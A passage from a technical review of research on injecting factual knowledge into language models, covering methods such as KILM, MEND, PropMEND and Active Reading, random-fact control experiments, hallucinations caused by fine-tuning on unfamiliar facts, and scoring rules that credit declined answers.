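MixCL made BART's replies more factual and more informative, whereas KILM left informativeness almost unchanged. MixCL's improvement is therefore less likely to come from caution alone, though a three-point scale is much coarser than a count of claims. MixCL matched KnowBART's factuality on seen topics but fell behind on unseen ones, and Sun and colleagues suspect that BART had forgotten some of what it knew about the unseen topics.

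## New entities in T5, and controls with random facts

To measure what added facts contribute, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, chose entities newer than T5, which Google trained in 2019. The tests cover television series, storms and other things that appeared in 2020 and 2021, along with some invented people.

They gave T5-large (770 million parameters) a one-sentence definition of an entity, then tested whether it could complete other sentences about that entity. They call this task "entity knowledge propagation". For example, a model that has learned that something is a television series should also predict that people can watch it.

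### Inferences and real sentences

Onoe and colleagues wrote one of the tests by hand. Each of its 170 sentences has a gap and a list of about ten possible answers, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. In 92 of the sentences, the definition contains the right answer, such as a singer's occupation. The rest need some common sense. For example, a reader can tell from the definition of *Dracula* as a horror serial that "Dracula makes me feel" should end with "scared" and not "athletic".

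The other test, which Onoe, Zhang and colleagues had introduced in *Entity Cloze By Date* (2022), uses real sentences. The definition is the opening sentence of an entity's Wikipedia article, and the test sentences come from later in the same article. In one, smoke from California's Dixie Fire caused "unhealthy air quality" across the western United States, and the model has to supply the quoted words. The definition says only that the fire is an active wildfire and names the counties where it is burning. The model has no options to choose from, so the score is the perplexity of the missing words (lower is better). Only 29 of the 1,000 gaps have an answer that appears in the definition, so Onoe and colleagues made an easier set of 152 gaps whose answers all appear there.

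The Wikipedia test includes no people, because a person may become well known many years after they are born. The only people in the study are the invented ones in the multiple-choice test.

### Definitions in the weights and in the prompt

Onoe and colleagues tried two main ways of putting a definition into T5's weights. One was fine-tuning, in which they hid a random span of one to five words in the definition and trained T5 to restore it. They started again from the original model for each entity.

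The other method, MEND, uses an additional network to edit the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights according to the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to lower the loss. MEND's network converts this gradient into a different change, meant to insert one fact without disturbing others. The network learns to do this from example edits. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, give its training loss as

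L = −c · ln p_new(y | x′) + KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

where p_old and p_new are the model's probabilities before and after the edit. The first term is small if the edited model gives the right answer y to a reworded question x′. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and here it penalises changes in the model's answers to an unrelated question. The constant c sets the balance between the two.

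For comparison, Onoe and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the entity's definition before the test sentence. They also tried this with the definition of another entity chosen at random.

| T5-large | Multiple choice, accuracy | Wikipedia gaps, perplexity | Easier gaps, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 42.9% | 17.0 | 14.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 64.7% | 17.0 | 14.3 |
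| MEND | 43.5% | 17.3 | 14.0 |
| Definition in the prompt | 73.5% | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| Random definition in the prompt | 42.4% | 15.8 | 13.6 |

Fine-tuning helped T5 a good deal on the multiple-choice test but not at all on the Wikipedia sentences. The definition contains useful information about those sentences, since perplexity fell to 12.4 when the definition was included in T5's input. Fine-tuning also lowered T5's accuracy on sentences about other entities from 42.9% to 38.2%. This drop was larger for GPT-Neo, a decoder-only model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 34.1% to 57.7% on the entity it had been trained on and fell from 34.1% to 18.3% on others.

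T5's unchanged perplexity is weaker evidence than it looks. Onoe and colleagues list a learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, that was more than 100 times smaller for the Wikipedia test than for the multiple-choice one. T5's scores also hardly moved on the easier gaps or on unrelated sentences, so the training may barely have altered the model. (For the easier gaps, Onoe and colleagues suggest that the hidden span often missed the words that fill them.) The GPT-Neo results are more convincing, because its perplexity on the Wikipedia sentences got worse with longer training on the definitions.

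Random definitions lowered T5's perplexity from 17.0 to 15.8, about a quarter of the improvement from the correct definitions, so not all of the benefit from the prompt comes from the facts in it. The 2022 paper reports a similar effect and suggests that the added text changes how T5 encodes the positions of words, or that a random definition sometimes contains something useful.

BART-large did not benefit from random definitions. In the 2022 tests, its perplexity on entities from 2020 and 2021 was 28.8 with no definition, 22.0 with the correct one and 33.7 with a random one. BART can therefore use a correct definition in its input.

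### Words shared between the definition and the test

Onoe and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-Neo helped mainly when the missing words appeared in the definition. Perplexity fell from 21.1 to 12.1 on the easier gaps, but only from 38.8 to 36.8 on the ordinary Wikipedia ones. Gains on the multiple-choice test were also larger when the definition and the test sentence shared more words, but this general overlap made almost no difference on the Wikipedia sentences.

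KILM trained BART on the description of Drew Fuller as an "American actor". If fine-tuning works as it did for GPT-Neo, this should help BART fill a gap with "American" or "actor" when a sentence mentions Fuller. It should help less with a sentence about his films, even though a reader could infer from the description that he has probably appeared in some.

It should not help at all with Fuller's date of birth, because even putting the description in the prompt wouldn't supply the date. The comparison with GPT-Neo is rough, because Onoe and colleagues trained on one isolated sentence at a time, whereas KILM placed millions of descriptions inside Wikipedia articles.

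### Training a model to use new facts

Later methods train the model on consequences of a fact as well as the fact itself. Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, used two copies of the same model. A language model first writes several sentences that continue the definition. One copy, the teacher, reads each sentence with the definition in front of it, and the other, the student, reads the sentence alone. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's probabilities after the entity's name:

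L = average over t of KL( p_teacher(· | definition, text before t) ‖ p_student(· | text before t) )

If the definition mentions Bangladesh, for instance, the teacher assigns a higher probability to "Dhaka" later in the sentence, and the student learns to do the same without being given the definition. Words that the definition doesn't help predict have little effect on training.

GPT-Neo's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences about entities from 2022 was 31.0 before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the definition lowered it to 28.5, and this method lowered it to 25.3. Putting the definition in the prompt gave 21.9.

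Padmanabhan and colleagues also gave the teacher the definition of a random entity, keeping the practice sentences unchanged, and perplexity rose to 33.6. The improvement therefore depended on correct information about the entity, not just on practice with Wikipedia-like text.

Liu and colleagues modified MEND by training its editing network on questions whose answers follow from a new fact, rather than on rewordings of the same question. They tested the resulting method, PropMEND, on a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters.

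| Llama 3.2 1B | Answer stated in the new fact | Answer not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Continued training on the fact | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |

PropMEND may have learned particular kinds of inference rather than a general skill. In another test, Liu and colleagues inserted facts about invented people into a small Qwen model and asked questions that depended on them. For example, they inserted the country where Adam Jacobson was born, then asked for that country's currency. PropMEND scored 64.0% when its editing network had trained on the same real-world entities and question types, but only 17.7% when both were new. Using a much larger editing network and over seven times as many training examples raised the score to 98.5% on familiar entities and question types, but only to 17.8% on new ones. In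 preliminary tests, PropMEND also tended to make longer answers worse, which would be a serious drawback for summaries and conversations.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, looked for the cause inside the model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on biomedical facts, such as which gene is active in an embryo and which drug targets that gene. The model recalled 99.6% of the single facts but correctly answered only 12.4% of the questions that combined two of them. T5 had the same difficulty after training on facts about films.

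Dai and colleagues then copied the model's internal vector for the entity in the question from one layer to another. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the combined questions rose to 50.4%. Copying the vector added no new information, so the model must already have stored many of the facts it had failed to use. They attribute this failure to training, which often stores a fact in layers that don't feed into the middle layers, where the model combines facts. The 50.4% is an upper limit, because they chose the layers by checking which ones produced the right answer. A training method based on this idea nearly doubled Qwen2.5's accuracy on combined questions.

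More varied training text also helps. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They graded each answer twice, once requiring the correct conclusion and once also accepting an answer that only stated the relevant fact. After training on one repeated statement, the second score was 26 to 28 points higher than the first, so the models could often state a fact but not apply it. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. It was still only 5.4 points when the examples were limited to rewordings and simple recall questions.

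Varied examples also helped the smaller model retain earlier facts. After learning twenty facts one at a time, it correctly answered 46% of questions about the earlier ones, compared with 1% after training on repeated statements. KILM describes an entity in the same words every time, although the surrounding article changes. Rewording the descriptions might therefore make them more useful to BART, but nobody has tried it.

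### Random facts in five injection methods

Unlike Padmanabhan and colleagues, who included a control with random definitions, most studies of knowledge injection only compare a model that has received facts with one that hasn't, which doesn't show whether the facts needed to be correct. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, tested this for five methods on 12 datasets. The methods match facts from a database to the names in a text, then add them to the model's input or internal vectors. Fu and colleagues replaced the matched facts with random ones from the same database, or in some tests with random numbers, during both training and testing.

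| Method and task | No added facts | Matched facts | Random facts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| ERNIE, classifying entities by type | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| LUKE, answering questions from a passage | – | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.3 |

(The scores are F1. The table omits the baseline for LUKE because it comes from a different underlying model.)

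In most cases, matched and random facts gave scores within a point of each other. On one dataset, ERNIE made the same prediction with either kind of fact for more than 99% of examples.

Fu and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation among several, that the models treat the added facts as noise. Noise can improve a model by making the training examples harder to memorise, and the gap between ERNIE's training and validation losses shrank with all three kinds of addition.

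Matched facts clearly helped ERNIE on FewRel, which tests whether a model can identify the relation between two entities. ERNIE scored 87.9 with matched facts and 85.6 with random ones. But Fu and colleagues suspect that the added facts revealed the answers, because ERNIE's entity vectors come from a method that makes the difference between two vectors represent the relation between the entities.

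The proposed remedy is to add simpler facts. For a text about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, these would be only that Grumpy Cat is a cat and that a cat is an animal. On FewRel, the model scored 87.3 with matched facts of this kind and 83.4 with random ones. This result is less persuasive because ERNIE's ordinary facts had also worked on FewRel. On the entity-type task, the difference was only 0.4 points. In a trial with ChatGPT, the number of correct answers rose from 44 to 46 out of 50, too small a change to mean much.

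The results don't show that knowledge injection is useless in general. Fu and colleagues worked mainly with encoder-only models, on tasks where the model labels or extracts parts of a text. Such tasks may need little outside knowledge, since the passage often makes clear that a word names a disease, for example. They also changed the facts only during fine-tuning and testing. ERNIE and LUKE had already learned about entities in pretraining, which could explain part of their advantage even when the later facts were random. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that injecting knowledge during pretraining has had some success, and KILM uses this approach.

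An experiment with T5 shows that pretraining can also raise scores without supplying any facts. In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) pretrained a small T5 on documents made of random three-letter strings, with tasks such as copying a marked sentence, and then fine-tuned it to write summaries. On CNN/DailyMail and a set of basketball reports, this pretraining gave on average 95% of the ROUGE-1 improvement that T5's normal pretraining gives. On XSum and a set of film reviews, it gave only 37%.

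Krishna and colleagues point out that XSum's summaries are shorter. The summaries also contain many facts that are not in the article, so real text may matter more there, though real text also teaches the model English. BART could already copy and write fluently before KILM, so it had less to gain from this kind of practice. But the experiment shows that higher word overlap alone doesn't prove that a model has learned facts.

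### The control that KILM lacks

Xu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on wrong descriptions. This would be easy to do by keeping the articles, markers, page titles and number of training steps the same and shuffling the descriptions among entities of the same kind. Drew Fuller might then become a "Norwegian ski jumper". The effect of KILM on any test score would split into two parts:

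KILM − BART = (shuffled − BART) + (KILM − shuffled)

The first bracket is the effect of more training and of learning to write descriptions, and the second is the effect of attaching each description to the right entity.

In the chat test, about 60% of KILM's informative replies contained no hallucination, compared with about 48% of BART's. If the model with shuffled descriptions also reached 60%, correct facts would not explain the improvement. The more likely cause would be a change in how BART writes, such as making fewer claims in each reply. If the shuffled model stayed near 48%, the correct descriptions would probably be responsible. A score between the two would suggest that both played a part.

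For appositives, the model trained on shuffled descriptions would presumably also write a description after almost every name. If judges accepted its descriptions as often as KILM's, BART could be guessing them from the sentence or the name. If they accepted far fewer, KILM's advantage would have to come from the content of the descriptions it was trained on. KILM made BART worse on birth dates and birthplaces. If training on shuffled descriptions made it worse by the same amount, that would suggest that the form of the training causes the damage.

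The shuffled model could also score below the original BART, because it would have learned false facts about particular people. The second bracket would then include the harm from wrong descriptions as well as the benefit of right ones, and would exaggerate how much BART had learned from KILM. Giving each person a new random description every time would reduce this problem, because BART would have no consistent falsehood to memorise and would learn only what descriptions usually look like.

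Some shuffled descriptions would also be right by chance. If p_d is the share of people with description d, the chance that a random description matches is

P(match) = Σ_d p_d²

Full descriptions would rarely match, but nationalities would match more often. If 40% of the people were American, for example, at least 16% (0.4²) of the shuffled descriptions would give the right nationality.

Another design avoids false descriptions. Researchers could train BART with KILM on correct descriptions of only a random half of the entities, then test it on both halves. The same model would write about both, so a general change in style or caution should affect them about equally. If its claims were true more often for the entities whose descriptions it had seen, the difference would directly estimate what it had learned from those descriptions.

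## Adding facts to larger decoder-only models

Unlike BART, a decoder-only model has no separate encoder and uses a single network to predict each token from the tokens before it. Studies of adding facts to these models have found results that seem to conflict. Fine-tuning a model on facts it hasn't learned can make it worse at recalling facts it has, yet training on huge amounts of varied text about new facts has raised accuracy on several sets of factual questions.

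### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Researchers had long suspected that training a model to state facts it has no basis for teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions made from Wikidata facts.

They first identified which facts were new to the model. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collecting one greedy answer and 16 randomly sampled ones for each set. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. If all ten greedy answers were right, they classed it as highly known, and if only some were, as maybe known. About 36% of the facts were unknown. One of these was the location of Benedict, which is in Hubbard County. The model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas.

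Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,142 questions and answers, each copy on facts from a single class. The test questions were about other entities. The table shows accuracy at the best stopping point, usually after five to ten passes through the data, and after 50 passes.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, stopped early | Highly known facts, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
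|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 98.7% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 98.4% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 95.6% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known test questions wrong, although it had answered them reliably before. No subject or answer occurred in both the training and test sets, so the new facts did not contradict the ones being tested.

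The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, which is why stopping early avoided most of the damage. Across mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple formula fitted the test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

Here K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half of the training set consists of unknown facts and the model learns them all, accuracy falls by about four points. Removing the unknown facts without replacing them prevented most of the decline, so a shortage of known examples was not the cause.

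These models answered every question, so lower accuracy means more wrong answers. The test doesn't show whether the model lost the old facts or still stored them but failed to produce them. Gekhman and colleagues count both cases as hallucination.

### Three thousand invented people

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented people because nobody can be sure which real facts were in a model's pretraining data. They made up 3,000 people, such as Darreus Hsiao, and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people through continued pre-training on short biographies, most of them in many different wordings. They then used half of the 2,000 as the source of known facts for fine-tuning and the other half for the test questions. They left the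 remaining 1,000 people out of the training data until fine-tuning, so the facts about them were new to the model.

One copy of the model was trained on questions about known people for all four attributes. For each of four other copies, the questions about one attribute were about unknown people instead. The last column of the table gives accuracy on 1,000 Wikidata questions that the original model could answer at least some of the time.

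| Attribute made unknown | Birth year | Death year | Major | University | Wikidata questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 65.0% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Birth year | 25.2% | 61.8% | 51.3% | 43.0% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 52.1% | 32.2% | 51.1% | 42.6% | 16.8% |
| Major | 53.9% | 62.7% | 24.4% | 44.5% | 16.5% |
| University | 52.8% | 63.5% | 50.8% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the changed attribute fell by at least half, even though the model had already been trained on all the facts in the test. Accuracy barely fell on the other attributes, for which the training data still contained known facts. Larger models did no better. Accuracy on the changed attribute fell by about 81% of its original value in Qwen3-8B and by 74% in Qwen2.5-32B, after only one pass through the data.

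Keeping a few familiar examples greatly reduced the loss of accuracy. When Dang and colleagues made some of the questions about an attribute unknown and kept the rest, accuracy fell slowly until unknown facts dominated. When they deleted the rest, even a small number of unknown facts reduced accuracy severely. Part of this loss may occur because these copies were never trained to answer that kind of question from memory. A copy trained on no questions about the attribute would show how much, but Dang and colleagues don't report one.

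KILM and most of the other methods tested on BART and T5 use continued pre-training rather than fine-tuning on questions. Dang and colleagues also tried continued pre-training, joining the questions and answers into continuous text and training the model to predict all of it. They then tested the model with five different prompts per question and counted the fact as known if any answer was right.

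| Attribute | Short run, known facts | Short run, unknown facts | Ten times the data, known facts | Ten times the data, unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 65.5% | 56.0% | 81.7% | 13.0% |
| Death year | 71.5% | 68.4% | 84.3% | 19.1% |
| Major | 42.9% | 36.8% | 54.5% | 1.3% |
| University | 43.0% | 42.6% | 66.4% | 1.4% |

The short run did mild damage, and the long one nearly wiped out recall of the changed attribute. Smaller batches and shorter text segments, which also increase the number of updates to the weights, did similarly severe damage. Dang and colleagues conclude that the number of updates determines the harm. Continued pre-training is therefore not always safe. But Dang's team trained only on questions and answers, whereas KILM put its descriptions inside ordinary articles and kept training BART on its original task alongside the new one.

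### Attention to the name, and KnownPatch

To answer a question about Darreus Hsiao's major, the model has to use the name. Dang and colleagues measured how much weight the attention layers gave to the name just before the model wrote the answer. The more unknown facts the training contained, the lower this weight and the model's accuracy were. That makes sense if the model is learning to guess. An unknown person's name doesn't help predict the answer, so at first the model can lower its loss most easily by relying on the words "What major did" and choosing a common subject, much as one might guess "politician" for Ruth Almond.

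To check that attention was a cause, they added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before training. Accuracy recovered substantially on the changed attribute and on the Wikidata questions. However, the attention weight on names fell further than it had without the penalty, both on the Wikidata questions and on the unchanged attributes. The experiment is good evidence that changes in the attention layers contribute to the errors, but weaker evidence that they do so by reducing attention to names.

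The damage also spread more to similarly worded tasks than to tasks with the same meaning. Dang and colleagues trained the model on unknown facts in one reasoning task, such as naming the field that a person's major belongs to, and tested it on variants of that task. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on variants with the same meaning in different words.

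Their remedy, KnownPatch, saves some known facts for the end of training. In the main test, the model trained on unknown facts for all four attributes and then on known facts, which made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. With 20%, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on the Wikidata questions was slightly higher. Shuffling the same data together worked less well. The patch also helped with an attribute missing from the final known facts, so it does more than remind the model of particular answers. But Dang and colleagues don't report how many of the new facts the model could still recall afterwards, which is crucial for knowledge injection because its purpose is to add those facts.

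### Many versions of each fact

Gekhman's experiment presented each new fact to the model as a single question and answer, up to 50 times. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, used far more varied text. In their method, a language model lists ways to study a document, such as putting its events on a timeline or linking them to related facts. The model then applies each one to the document, and the resulting texts become training data.

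They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with 3,449 hard questions from SimpleQA and the Wikipedia articles that contain the answers. They also used FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. Each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words.

| Training text | SimpleQA questions from Wikipedia | FinanceBench, looking up information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
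| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| None, but documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

On the Wikipedia questions, the trained model did as well from memory as the original model did when given the documents. Lin and colleagues found that the Active Reading texts contained slightly fewer of the answers than the generated questions did. But the Active Reading texts were more varied, which is the most likely reason for their success.

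When Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many articles, still under 2% of Wikipedia, recall of the original facts dropped sharply. It recovered when they raised the learning rate and mixed in much more ordinary pretraining text. For the final model, WikiExpert-8B, they generated a trillion tokens from all of Wikipedia, added a trillion tokens of ordinary text and trained the model on the combined text four times. Accuracy on the full SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. It also rose from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA. Some other skills declined, with the score on a school mathematics test falling from 54.4 to 48.6.

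Scores rose on all three question sets, which is evidence against a general loss of old facts. Unlike the experiments that found harm, Active Reading used varied wording and a large share of ordinary text. Either difference could explain its better result, and no experiment has separated their effects.

Lin and colleagues report only the share of correct answers. If both models answered every SimpleQA question, wrong answers fell from about 93% to 77%, but some of the responses not counted as correct may have been refusals. The errors they print are plausible. When asked who won an engineering award in 2010, one partly trained model answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year.

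Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, try to make wrong answers less likely as well as right answers more likely, as MixCL did with BART. They argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. If most shoes in the training text are red, a model may learn to write "red" after "shoes are", whatever the brand. Their method collects the wrong answers that a model most often favours for each type of question, then pairs them with the right answer. For an answer a, let g(a) be the change in ln p(a) since the start of training. The loss is

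L = −ln σ(β · [g(right) − g(wrong)]) + λ · L_text

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β and λ are constants, and L_text is the ordinary loss on the correct statement. The model can reduce the first term merely by making the wrong answer less likely, so the second is there to make the right one more likely.

Results on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, show that both terms matter.

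| Model | Before training | First term only | Second term only | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

The training examples came from PopQA itself, so these scores measure how well the models learned the facts they were given, not whether they became more truthful about anything else. Most scores on general tests fell slightly, and the largest drop, from 71.8 to 66.1, was on a set of reasoning tasks. Like Lin and colleagues, Liu and colleagues don't report wrong answers and refusals separately.

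The models may already have stored many of the facts. For the question "What is Yungay the capital of?", the right answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among the 50 candidates that Qwen produced before training. But that answer repeats the name in the question, so Qwen could also have produced it by guessing.

### Facts that appear once in training

The result by Kalai and colleagues mentioned in the opening section links a model's errors to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If 20% of the birds in a sample belong to species that occur in it only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the training examples are birthdays mentioned once, about 20% of later birthday questions should concern people whose birthdays the model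 has never seen. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but their share of the examples indicates how many others are missing.

The full statement is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and δ measures poor calibration. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for a million. The familiar figure of 20% is thus an approximation for very large datasets.

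The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. It also assumes that the training data have no errors and that later questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. KILM's data doesn't fit the first assumption well because descriptions like "American actor" are partly predictable, even though 40.5% of its entities appear just once. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where developers add facts they have chosen, since that changes the distribution.

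The calibration term explains why the result applies only to models fresh from pretraining. If multiplying the probabilities of all the model's more likely statements by some factor would lower the loss, pretraining tends to make that change. It continues until no such factor helps, at which point δ is zero. Later training can have other goals. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors, but is very badly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

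### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

Benchmarks give developers little reason to build a model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for that answer, which rewards guessing, and the tenth gives partial credit.

They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, the average gain from answering is then

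p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50% a wrong answer costs one point, and with 90% it costs nine.

An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues shows how much the scoring matters. They replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" in a training set where half of the facts were unknown to the model. The counts below are calculated from their published rates, and some rows add up to 99 because of rounding.

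| Out of 100 test questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, stopped early | 43 | 57 | 0 | 43.0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, stopped early | 36 | 22 | 41 | 61.8% |
| Original answers, 50 passes | 39 | 61 | 0 | 38.8% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 passes | 34 | 21 | 44 | 61.8% |

Precision rose by 19 points or more, but the number of right answers fell. The gain came from caution rather than added knowledge, which precision alone would not have shown. Liu and colleagues object that training a model to say "I don't know" merely hides its ignorance. That is correct as a point about knowledge, but the early-stopped model also made 35 fewer false statements per 100 questions while giving only seven fewer right answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the model's score rises from −14 to +14. The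 score improves whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of a point.

Precision can also hide large differences between models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge in many fields, reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. These two figures give approximate counts for three models from late 2025.

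| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 42% |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku had almost the same precision, although GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right answers and more than twice as many wrong ones. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had equal knowledge by this measure, but Grok 4 declined more often when it lacked the answer.

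The number of wrong answers is also a poor measure on its own. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) put 200 SimpleQA questions to two small models without instruction training, Pythia and Mamba. Each model got only three right. Pythia got fewer wrong (187, against Mamba's 195) because it declined or wrote gibberish ten times, while Mamba did so twice.

### Fewer errors at the same length

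In longer answers, a model can also avoid errors by writing less. Sadi and colleagues checked for this in a second experiment, with three models trained to follow instructions. They collected 111 answers in which the model stated a wrong fact and then built further claims on it. They cut each answer off at the mistake, inserted the correct fact and let the model continue from there.

The share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. The new text was about as long as the original, with a median of 28 words after the mistake compared with 29. Sadi and colleagues excluded refusals from the comparison, so a model that declined to continue did not count as accurate.

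Inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well as inserting the correct one, so the improvement may not have come from the fact being correct. Of the 97 answers that the models continued both times, 45% contained a further error after the correct fact and 39% after the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. The models also didn't know the facts in question. When asked again without an earlier answer to build on, they got only two of the 111 right.

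So the number of false claims can fall by half without any gain in knowledge or loss of length. Some of the drop probably comes from how Sadi and colleagues selected the answers. They chose originals in which further claims followed a mistake, and almost any new continuation would contain fewer errors than those. The new text may also have been vaguer. They counted the false and unsupported claims in each continuation but not the true ones, and a vague sentence can be as long as one full of names and dates.
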